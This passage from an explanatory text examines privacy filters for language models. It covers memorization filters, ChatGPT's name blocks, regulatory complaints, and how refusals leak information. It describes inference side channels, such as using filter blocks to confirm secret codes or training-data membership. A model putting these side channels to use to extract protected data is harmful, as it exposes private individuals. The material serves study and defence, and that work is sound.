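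In the experiments, MemFree's store held only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the training data. GPT-Neo, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they were not in the store. The test counted only exact copies of a whole 50-token continuation, so it could have missed shorter copied stretches.

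Leaving rare text out of the filter saves a lot of space but weakens privacy protection, because personal information may appear only a few times in the training data. A forum post about somebody's illness may appear twice, while a software licence may appear thousands of times.

Counting exact repeats also misses passages that exist in several slightly different versions. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that planted invented sequences in training data. A test of whether the model had learned a sequence scored 0.90 after ten identical copies and 0.59 after a single copy, where 0.5 is chance. It still scored 0.68 when the ten copies differed from one another in about a third of their tokens. Hardly any 10-gram would appear ten times in such a set, so MemFree's store would leave the passage out.

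### Choosing the length of a match

The filter blocks common phrases if *n* is too small, and if *n* is too large it misses revealing sentences that are too short to contain a stored n-gram. Ippolito and colleagues chose 10 after looking at examples, and they describe the choice as cautious. At this setting, the filter stops the model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

To estimate how often the filter would interfere with ordinary answers, the researchers checked how many model answers in standard test sets contained a stored 10-gram. Among summaries of US bills, 88.6% did, often because they included a law's title, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The researchers suggest not storing 10-grams from sources that a model may freely quote, such as legal documents.

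The right length also depends on the language. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and splits words in other languages into more tokens, so ten tokens cover less text. In one test set with English and Russian versions, the store contained 4.7% of the English 10-grams and 42.9% of the Russian ones. A filter tuned on English could make a model almost unusable in Russian.

### Why a phone number is too short

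With *n* set to 10, MemFree never compares fewer than ten tokens. The phone number 555-0142 probably takes up three to five. If a training document contains "Ring Maria on 555-0142 after six" and the model writes "Her number is 555-0142", the two sentences have only the number in common, which is too short for the filter to block.

Reducing *n* to 4 would not help much. The store would then hold most ordinary four-token English phrases, so the model could hardly finish a sentence. It would also hold vast numbers of short digit strings from prices, dates and part numbers. A Bloom filter records only that a sequence occurred, so it would block a harmless order reference as readily as a private phone number.

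Single facts are even harder to block because they have no fixed wording. "Maria Lopez has diabetes", "Ms Lopez is diabetic" and "Lopez injects insulin" disclose the same illness, but the only word they all share is her surname.

### Close copies

Exact matching fails in the reply about the baker's son, and Ippolito and colleagues found the same failure in real models. When MemFree removed a memorised token, the model sometimes continued with the same text apart from a spelling mistake, a different punctuation mark or a synonym. Many of these close copies were lists of numbers.

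To find out how much memorization exact-match tests miss, Ippolito and colleagues also counted close copies in the output of models without a filter. They measured closeness with BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in a reply that also occur in the original, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for replies shorter than the original. Identical texts score 1. The researchers counted a reply as memorized if it scored above 0.75, which in the worst case doubled the measured rate of memorization.

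A copy can pass an exact filter and still exceed that threshold. If a model copies 50 words but replaces every tenth one, no run of ten words matches the original, yet the BLEU score is about 0.76. The threshold still misses paraphrases. "The baker's son quit speaking after the blaze" scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the newspaper's sentence.

Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by inspecting examples, and they caution that it may count too many replies as copies or too few. They are not sure a human judge would call every reply above it a copy, although an appendix states that all the examples they examined above the threshold were unambiguous. They also warn against simply building it into a filter, since that could cause many false alarms.

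### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has had a memorization filter since 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the first version as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. In its FAQ at the time, GitHub also promised that the filter would catch "near matches". Ippolito and colleagues found that it still let through close copies of public code.

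GitHub soon concluded that blocking did not suit every user. GitHub (2023) announced a test version of Copilot that could instead list the repositories where the matching code appeared and their licences.

Users can now choose whether Copilot allows or blocks suggestions that match public code. If they block matches, most Copilot products compare each suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub's site and hide any match or near match, according to GitHub. The documentation does not define a near match. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and it leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

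The setting is less dependable for Copilot's agents, which can write whole programs. GitHub's *Application card* warns that three of them (the cloud agent, the command-line tool and Spark) may output matching code even when the user has chosen to block it. The cloud agent records such matches in its log, but Spark gives no reference to the source.

Copilot's filter deals mainly with licensing. It offers little protection to a programmer whose email address appears in a comment, because an address is much shorter than 150 characters.

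### Near-copies in newer models

Later research confirms that exact matching misses much copied text, though the amount varies between models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and compared its next 50 with the original. The second row of the table counts a passage if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a copy.

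| Share of passages copied | Exactly | With up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's most likely continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| With a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates were close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, which suggests that the model was not just guessing the text it copied. This check matters because a model can also reproduce text that is simply predictable, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues, though the distinction makes little difference to the person described.

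Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 2, a 2023 model, on *The Great Gatsby*. For the largest version, 1,606 passages reached the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. The model could not produce the exact text of 1,289 of these under the sampling settings, but for at least one of them it had an over 85% chance of producing a near-copy. For the smallest version, only 76 passages needed near-copies to reach the threshold.

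Many of the differences were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash. A filter can easily catch copies like these by ignoring spacing and punctuation, but copies with substituted words are harder to catch.

The gap between exact and approximate memorisation is wider in Google's models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) counts a continuation as approximately memorised if its edit distance from the original is at most 10%. By that measure, approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, although the two combined were much rarer than in earlier models. A filter that blocks only exact matches would therefore have less memorised text to catch in these models, but would miss most of it.

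Google also ran a detector for personal information over the memorised outputs and found none, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for the Gemini 2 models. This is good evidence that the models rarely recite phone numbers or addresses, because the detector tends to flag too much. It is weaker evidence about passages like the one on the baker's son, which fit none of a detector's usual categories.

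Google has also tried to prevent memorization during training by using differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect the model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model trained this way, in which Google detected no exact or approximate memorization. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues noted that no leading language model used the method, because it made models worse.

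### Rewriting copied passages

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a filter that works on finished replies and needs no access to the model's probabilities. Its Bloom filter holds every 25-character sequence in a protected collection, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. When overlapping sequences in a reply match, BloomScrub joins them into one quotation. If the longest quotation exceeds a limit, BloomScrub gives a second language model a list of the quotations and has it rewrite the reply. BloomScrub checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. After a set number of rounds, it can refuse to answer.

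Zhang and colleagues tested it on a Llama 3.1 model they had trained further on news articles. This table gives the length, in characters, of the longest stretch of text that any reply shared with the article it was continuing.

| | No filter | MemFree | BloomScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 542 | 73 | 54 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 314 | 164 | 50 |

Without refusals, 10.9% of the replies in the first test and 5.6% in the second still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters from the collection. A notable share of these contained long names, such as the 62-character name of a church. Allowing refusals reduced both figures to zero.

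BloomScrub is better suited to protecting copyright than privacy. US copyright law generally leaves facts free for anyone to use, so Zhang and colleagues designed the rewriting to preserve facts. A good rewrite of the newspaper's sentence would still tell the reader what happened to the baker's son, although the article would be harder to find with a search engine.

Stopping a model from paraphrasing a passage is much harder. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on five old novels until it had memorised parts of them, then compared three defences. The first lowers the score of each token to which a small model trained on the same novels assigns a high probability. The second trains the model to refuse rather than copy. The third checks the model's internal activity before it answers and refuses if that activity suggests the model is recalling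 a novel.

| | Share of the original copied word for word | Retellings flagged, of 200 | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3% | 10 | None |
| Lowering token scores | 19.2–20.3% | 7–8 | Slightly worse answers |
| Training to refuse | 0.2% | 11 | 58% of factual answers became repetitive or garbled |
| Reading internal activity | 2.9% | 1 | Refused 16% of permitted factual questions |

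Training the model to refuse nearly eliminated exact copying but had no effect on retellings. The side effect was much milder in a second model, Mistral 7B, where it affected about 10% of factual answers. The third defence seems to have solved the problem of retellings by refusing 168 of the 200 questions about the plots. Alshehyari and colleagues flagged one of the 32 answers it allowed, or 3.1%, compared with 5% when the model had no defence.

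## Blocking named people in consumer chatbots

A developer cannot list every private fact a model might repeat about someone, or every false claim it might invent. Stopping any reply that contains the person's name is much easier. In late 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found by accident that it stopped replies containing any of a handful of names.

### How "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT

Questions about the name David Mayer first appeared on Reddit on November 26, 2024, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and harms involving AI. When users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began to answer, stopped, erased what it had written and displayed an error message, according to another report in the database.

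404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* added David Faber and Brian Hood. Mind Matters discussed Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

The erased text suggests that the block was an output filter rather than a trained refusal, because the model had started a normal answer before other software removed it.

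OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and the company fixed the error within days. Spokesman Metin Parlak told reporters that OpenAI did not comment on individual cases, according to the AI Incident Database. The other names still stopped ChatGPT after the fix.

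Those tests date from early December 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the models that ChatGPT used then, but the names may still trigger errors, because replacing a model does not remove a block that sits outside it.

### Who had complained

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime. They were discussing a defamation case against OpenAI.

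Threats to sue do not fully explain which names OpenAI blocked. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error when a reporter tested it. The work of Zittrain and Turley is cited in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error either.

Mind Matters suggested that the people concerned might have asked for limits on information about them online, which is possible because European law allows such requests. ZME Science reported that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, the best-known candidate for "David Mayer", denied making such a request. A legal complaint is therefore a good explanation for the block on Hood's name, but only a guess for the other names.

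### One name, many people

A filter that matches a name compares only characters, so it cannot distinguish between people who share that name. Several people are called David Mayer, including a historian. ChatGPT stopped when it reached the name, whichever of them the user meant, but it answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. If the block was meant for David Mayer de Rothschild, it would have stopped replies about the historian while allowing replies about de Rothschild under the shorter name.

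Suppose 200 people share a name, one of them has asked for protection, and users ask about all of them equally often. Only one blocked reply in 200 would concern the person who asked, a precision of 0.5%. Precision is higher for rare names, but a developer who receives a request from a John Smith can hardly use name blocking.

Blocking a name can also affect the person using the chatbot. Futurism reported that when a user changed their own name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, the chatbot would not acknowledge the new name.

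Blocking causes more problems when the prompt includes a document. 404 Media found that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in the prompt. A school secretary who pasted in the minutes of a meeting and asked for a summary would get an error if one of the 30 people present was called David Mayer, even if the summary didn't need to mention him. Masking would have hidden only his name. A chatbot that reads web pages can also open one that contains a blocked name, and the user, who never typed the name, may have no idea why the answer stopped. An error that occurs with one name but not others also reveals something about which names are blocked.

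A more careful filter would identify the person by checking for details such as an employer or home town, instead of relying on the name alone. The developer would have to store more information about the person to do this, even though that person has asked for less of it to circulate. The filter would also have to handle replies that mention the name but none of the details.

A filter could instead block a single claim. For Hood, it might stop replies that link him to a bribery conviction and allow replies about his council. But the true account also contains his name and the word "bribery", so a filter that matches those words cannot distinguish "Hood took part in the bribery" from "Hood reported the bribery". A language model acting as a judge probably could, though more slowly.

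### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, to have the data erased. It also requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay.

Whatever a language model has learned about a person is spread over billions of numbers, which also encode everything else it can do. A wrong date of birth therefore cannot be corrected by changing one entry, as it can in a customer database.

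The Austrian campaign group noyb has tested these rights against OpenAI twice. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes the group's April 2024 complaint to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it was unable to. OpenAI said it could block prompts containing his name, but that this would block all information about him.

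That all-or-nothing limit is partly a design choice. A filter could look for a birth date near Schrems's name and mask only the date. It would hide the correct date as well as wrong ones unless OpenAI stored the correct date for comparison, and it could easily miss a reply that gave his age instead.

The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the story included his real home town and the correct number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys it described was close to the real one.

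No detector of personal information is built to catch this kind of reply. It might find the name and the town, but it cannot check whether the murders happened. Replacing Holmen's name with a label would have protected him from most readers, but he had typed the name himself, so he would still have seen the story and known it was about him.

In his complaint, Holmen asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. He also asks the regulator to temporarily restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine.

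### What the complaints have achieved

Both complaints ended up in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office usually takes the lead, and OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin. noyb argued that Norway's regulator could decide the Norwegian case itself because the Dublin office was mostly a sales operation and the American company made the real decisions, but the case still went to Ireland.

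noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the Austrian case, shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending more than a year and a half after noyb filed it. The Irish regulator had taken over the Norwegian case by June 2025, according to noyb. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, wrote in October 2026 that it was still handling that complaint.

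The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a third dispute, which ended in a settlement. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data used to train its models. OpenAI replied that it did not link the text in its training data to identities and had no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but found none belonging to this person. It conceded that such a search could not find everything about a person. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs.

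The complainant had objected to an earlier reply from OpenAI but did not answer when the regulator asked whether the matter was resolved, so the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn. The settlement shows that OpenAI can offer more than a block on a name, at least for data that somebody can specify exactly, but it does not establish that the offer satisfies the law.

Formal decisions are scarce. In late 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a valid legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an opinion piece written the day after the annulment, calls the regulator's decision the only final European one about the period of ChatGPT's launch. The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether the judges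 rejected the findings or only the fine.

The same article points out that regulators have gotten companies to change their products without fining them. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and gave people a way to keep their data out of training.

### How regulators treat output filters

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. Its main statement on language models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested. Two of the opinion's arguments involve output filters.

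One argument is about whether a model is anonymous, since the GDPR would not apply to an anonymous model. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

A filter can help with the second condition but may do nothing for the first, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect less resistance to attacks from a model that only a company's employees can use than from one that anybody can download. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

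The other argument concerns "legitimate interest", the legal basis many companies rely on to train models without asking for consent. To use it, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. If they do, the company can add safeguards to change the balance. The EDPB gives output filters as one example, used to prevent a model from storing, repeating or generating personal data.

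The EDPB says that measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards. If a company needs a filter to meet its duty of accuracy, for example, it cannot also count that filter in its favour as an extra safeguard. The EDPB lists other possible safeguards separately, such as letting people report that a model has memorised their data so that the developer can try to remove it, and does not treat a filter as a substitute for them.

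Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied this approach to Meta, which planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 after the regulator raised concerns, and revised it after the EDPB's opinion. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists output filters among the improvements, alongside removing identifiers from the data and a simpler objection form. It gives no figures for what the filters catch, but the regulator required a report from Meta, due in October 2025, on how well all its safeguards worked.

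Much of this work happens before a product reaches the public. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator tries to influence the product's design. This can get a filter installed sooner than a court case would, but it gives outsiders few public rulings on whether a filter is good enough.

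Ireland's Data Protection Commission has insisted that companies keep some data out of training altogether. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The regulator was particularly concerned about people who write to someone with such an agent without knowing that it can read their messages.

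### The Canadian investigation

The most detailed public account of ChatGPT's safeguards is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with three provincial regulators. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and considers measures OpenAI introduced later.

OpenAI told the investigators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private details such as home addresses, even when the details were publicly available and the person was well known. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5 withheld them 98% of the time and GPT-4 100%. OpenAI provided no evidence to support these figures and did not let the investigators examine its systems.

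Even if the figures are right, a 2% failure rate would mean 20,000 disclosures per million such requests. The perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests, since a model that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

The tests also left out some of the personal information that the law covers. OpenAI had no measure of how often its models repeated opinions or rumours about people, which are personal information under Canadian law and can do more damage than a phone number. The regulators also concluded that OpenAI had not met its duties on accuracy. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* adds that the regulators objected that users had no way to access, correct or delete the data.

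OpenAI responded with a new tool that masks identifying details of private individuals in training data. After some training on similar examples, the tool found 98 to 99% of the personal information in PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset on which OpenAI's Privacy Filter also scored well.

The federal commissioner accepted that masking the training data, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, could significantly reduce disclosures in replies, and declared that part of the complaint conditionally resolved. But the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta declared it unresolved. In their view, OpenAI had not shown that it met their provinces' consent requirements when it collected the data, and the new safeguards did not change that.

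### Hiding a statement or correcting it

There is a good case that suppression is enough. A false story about someone does harm when people read it, and a filter can, within hours, stop new readers from seeing it. Most users of a commercial chatbot can reach the model only through the company's service, so a reply that the service blocks cannot hurt anyone outside it.

European law already allows something similar for search engines. Since a 2014 ruling against Google, people have been able to get certain results removed from searches for their names, while the web pages stay online. noyb's complaint about Holmen cites that ruling, but on a different point.

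Erasure may also be impossible in a case like Holmen's. Since nobody had accused him of anything, the training data presumably contained no article about the murders. The model generated the story from patterns in other texts, so there was no false document for OpenAI to delete.

The search-engine comparison works less well for a name block, because a search engine removes particular links and still shows the rest, whereas ChatGPT refused to produce anything about the people on its list. A user who had heard that Brian Hood took bribes and asked ChatGPT whether it was true would have received an error. The user would not have learned that Hood had reported the bribery, and might well have taken the error as a sign of his guilt.

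The information also remains in the model. The EDPB describes training data as "absorbed" in a model's parameters, from which someone may still be able to extract it. The false story can return if the company offers the same model through another product, or if the filter fails and the system delivers replies without checking them. A filter also doesn't reach people who have already read the story. noyb notes that Holmen's original conversation, including the false answer, still existed when it filed the complaint.

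According to noyb, as reported in heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen because newer versions search the web before they answer. Searching gives the user an answer instead of the error that a name block produces. It works only if the model runs a search and the web has accurate information about the person, which is less likely for a private person than for a mayor.

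| Remedy | What someone who asks about the person sees | What stays in the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the name | An error | Everything |
| Blocking one false claim | An answer without the claim, if the filter recognises it | Everything |
| Searching the web first | An answer based on current pages, if there are any | Everything |
| Fine-tuning the model | Probably a corrected answer | Possibly traces of the old one |
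| Filtering future training data | No change until the next model | Everything |

Only the second and third remedies can work quickly and still give the user an answer. A name block makes most sense as an emergency measure, for the days or weeks a company needs to develop something better. OpenAI was still blocking Hood's name about 20 months after news of his complaint appeared.

### Officials and crimes

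Several of the blocked names belonged to people whose work the public has reason to discuss. Hood was an elected mayor. Scorza helped run a regulator that had temporarily banned ChatGPT and then investigated it, so a user who asked ChatGPT to summarize an article quoting him on that case would not have received the summary.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a company needs to process the data for free expression and information. The Canadian regulators noted that limits on ChatGPT may also limit constitutionally protected freedom of expression, including that of its users, and considered this when judging whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate.

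Blocking home addresses and private phone numbers is easier to justify, because the public seldom needs them, even for a head of government, and a stalker can use them immediately. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its masking tool removes a public figure's home address but can keep a business address. This distinction seems sensible, but the tool has to classify people as public figures or private individuals, and some, such as local councillors or the victims of a widely reported crime, are hard to classify.

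Crimes are harder to filter because European law gives extra protection to data about criminal convictions, but voters have a strong interest in knowing that a candidate has a conviction for fraud. A filter that blocked every mention of a crime next to a name would hide that fact. It would also affect people who write about crime for a living. heise online mentions a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it confused the journalist with the cases in the journalist's articles. Blocking mentions of crimes near the reporter's name would have stopped the false accusation, but also any accurate answer about the reporter's work.

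A better rule for accusations would let the chatbot state that someone has a conviction only when it can link to a reliable source, and otherwise require it to say that it found none. A mayor convicted of fraud could not then use a privacy request to hide the court's verdict, and the chatbot would have had no source for the invented story about Holmen. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a private person's minor conviction from 20 years ago that a newspaper reported accurately at the time but nobody has much reason to look up now.

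## What a blocked answer reveals

When a chatbot returns an error for one person's name but answers normally for others, the user can learn something from the error. Database researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed, in systems that answer questions about groups of people without showing individual records.

### Refusals in statistical databases

A hospital may let researchers ask for totals, averages and maximums from its records but not for the records themselves. Several answers that are harmless on their own can still together reveal one person's details. Query auditing is meant to prevent this. Software called an auditor checks each answer before it is released and blocks it if, combined with earlier answers, it would expose a value from someone's record.

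Suppose a database holds the number of sick days that three employees took last year, and an auditor program blocks any answer that would reveal one employee's number. A user asks for the largest of the three values and learns that it is 9, then asks for the largest of the first two. If one of the first two is 9, the auditor can safely answer "9", because the user can't tell which one it is. If both are below 9, the answer would show that the third value is 9, so the auditor refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the refusal also shows that the third value is 9.

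A refusal can expose everyone at once. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example by Kobbi Nissim in which a user knows that three values add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The answer would expose someone only if it were 5, because then all three values must be 5. If an auditor refuses only in that case, the user can infer from the refusal that every value in the database is 5.

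A user can also learn more by combining a refusal with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. The user can conclude that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100, since only then would the sum reveal each value closely. The auditor then discloses that the second and third add up to 50. This rules out a second value near 100, so the first two must be near 0 and the third near 50. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that accounts for what each refusal has revealed when judging the next question.

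### Deciding without looking at the data

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a more thorough remedy. Its auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. It considers every set of values that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would expose someone under any of them. The method is called simulatable because the user could run a copy of the auditor and predict each refusal, so the user learns nothing from a refusal.

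In the sick-days example, the values 4, 6 and 9 fit the first answer, and if those were the real values, the second answer would expose the third employee. The simulatable auditor therefore blocks the second answer, whatever the real values are.

| Real values | Auditor that looks at the data | Simulatable auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 9 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 4, 9, 6 | Answers "9" | Refuses |
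| 9, 6, 4 | Answers "9" | Refuses |

If each employee is equally likely to have the largest value, two in three of the simulatable auditor's refusals withhold a harmless answer.

An auditor that is not allowed to look at the data can end up refusing far more questions. Suppose a user asks how many of 50 employees have diabetes. The answer could be 50, which would reveal that every employee has it, so the auditor has to refuse every question of this kind. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also proposed a looser standard, under which an answer is acceptable if it only slightly changes the user's estimate of any one person's value.

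Auditing a chatbot this way would be even harder. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that auditing can take an infeasible amount of computation, and that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two questions together expose someone. Chatbot users ask questions in ordinary language, which is richer than any database's query language.

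### Reading the reply or only the question

The distinction still helps in judging output filters. A filter that checks the reply resembles the auditor that uses the data, because its decision can depend on the protected information. A filter that checks only the question can resemble the simulatable auditor if its rules contain nothing private.

Suppose a colleague asks the heating company's assistant why Maria Lopez is away on Thursday, and the company wants to keep medical reasons private.

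| Reason for the absence | Filter reads the reply | Filter reads only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Training course | "She is on a training course." | Refusal |
| Hospital appointment | Refusal | Refusal |

With the first filter, a refusal suggests a medical reason, and how strongly depends on the filter's errors. If 100 of 1,000 absences are medical, and the filter blocks 95% of the medical reasons and 2% of the others, it blocks 95 medical reasons and 18 others. A colleague who gets a refusal can then be 84% sure that the reason is medical, which is the filter's precision. A more precise filter raises fewer false alarms, but each of its refusals reveals more.

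The second filter refuses all 1,000 questions, so a refusal leaves the chance of a medical reason at 10%, as it was before the colleague asked. But it also blocks 900 harmless answers, and it can't catch a detail that nobody asked for. If the colleague asks when Maria Lopez is free on Thursday, the model may mention the hospital anyway, and only a filter that reads the reply can remove that detail.

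### Names, labels and copied text

A name block can reveal information even if it checks only the user's question, because the user does not have the list of blocked names and so cannot predict which ones will cause an error. The error is a fairly reliable sign that a name is on the list, but the reason is much harder to infer, as the guesses about "David Mayer" showed. A developer could replace the error with the reply the chatbot gives about people for whom it has no reliable information. This would hide a private person's name among millions of others that get the same reply, but it would look odd for a public figure such as an elected mayor.

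A mask's label can reveal personal information. The label {PHONE} reveals very little, since almost everyone has a phone number. But a colleague who reads "She is away because of {HEALTH CONDITION}" learns most of what the filter should have hidden. A neutral label such as {REMOVED} reveals less, although the surrounding words may still show what type of information was masked, as in "She is being treated for {REMOVED}". The presence of a mask can also be informative. If a personnel form shows "Medical restrictions: none" for most employees and a mask for one, readers know that this employee has a restriction. Masking that field on every form prevents this.

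Memorization filters block passages that occur in the training data, so a blocked answer can reveal what that data contains. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even with text the model had not memorized. The risk depends on the collection the filter checks. GitHub Copilot's current filter compares code with public repositories, so a match reveals only that similar public code exists. A filter built from a clinic's patient notes would be riskier, because a match could reveal that someone was a patient.

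Any filter that looks up private values can confirm them by blocking a reply. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes such a filter for a company whose secret codes have nine digits. When a reply contains a nine-digit number, the filter checks whether the number is in a database of sensitive codes. If the filter blocks only the numbers it finds there, a block confirms that the number is a real code. Blocking every nine-digit number would not confirm which codes are real, but it would also remove harmless order references.

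Filters on questions can also have this weakness if they compare each question with those of other users. In tests on an image classifier, Debenedetti and colleagues found that such a filter could reveal what other people had submitted.

### Why a filter can void a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy, which Google used to train its VaultGemma model, limits how much any one record can change what a system outputs. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, defines it by comparing two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

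Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. Dwork points out that, under the inequality, an output that is impossible with one dataset must also be impossible with the other, because any multiple of zero is zero.

A memorization filter breaks this rule. Suppose a developer trains a model with differential privacy and then adds a filter that blocks exact copies of training text. If the training data includes the newspaper article about the baker's son, the filter gives its sentence a probability of 0. If the article is absent, the model might write the same sentence by chance, perhaps once in a billion replies. The inequality would then require one in a billion to be at most exp(ε) × 0, which is impossible for any ε. Blocking only passages that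 occur at least ten times does not help, because one more record can raise a count from nine to ten.

The differential privacy guarantee still holds for the model's own output, but the user sees the combined output of the model and the filter. Further processing can weaken the guarantee only if the software consults the private data again, as a memorization filter does. A detector that just looks for phone numbers in the reply therefore doesn't weaken it.

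Debenedetti and colleagues measured how large the gap can be for a different component, software that removes near-duplicate images before training. The training step alone guaranteed an ε of 1, but for the whole system ε was at least 7.5. The limit on how much one record can change an output's probability therefore rose from a factor of about 2.7 to at least 1,800. They still recommend removing duplicates, because models readily memorise repeated data.

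A similar argument supports using memorisation filters on most of today's models, which have no formal guarantee to lose. The argument is much weaker for VaultGemma, because a filter would void its guarantee. The filter would also catch almost nothing, since Google detected no memorised text in the model's output.

### Uniform refusals

The easiest precaution is to use the same message for every refusal, so that the user cannot tell which rule caused it. The timing of refusals has to match as well. ChatGPT's name block was conspicuous partly because the chatbot began an answer and then erased it. The drawback of identical messages is that a user who does not know why a question was refused cannot tell whether to rephrase it, ask a person or complain.

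Even the politest, vaguest refusal reveals the reason for an absence if the filter refuses only when the absence is medical. The filter therefore has to apply the same rule to every absence, as well as using the same wording. How much useful information this withholds depends on who is asking. Maria Lopez's colleague only wants to arrange a meeting, so the assistant can say "She is unavailable until 11" about every absence without withholding anything the colleague needs. That kind of answer would be much less useful to a manager planning cover for a long illness.

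### Adding randomness

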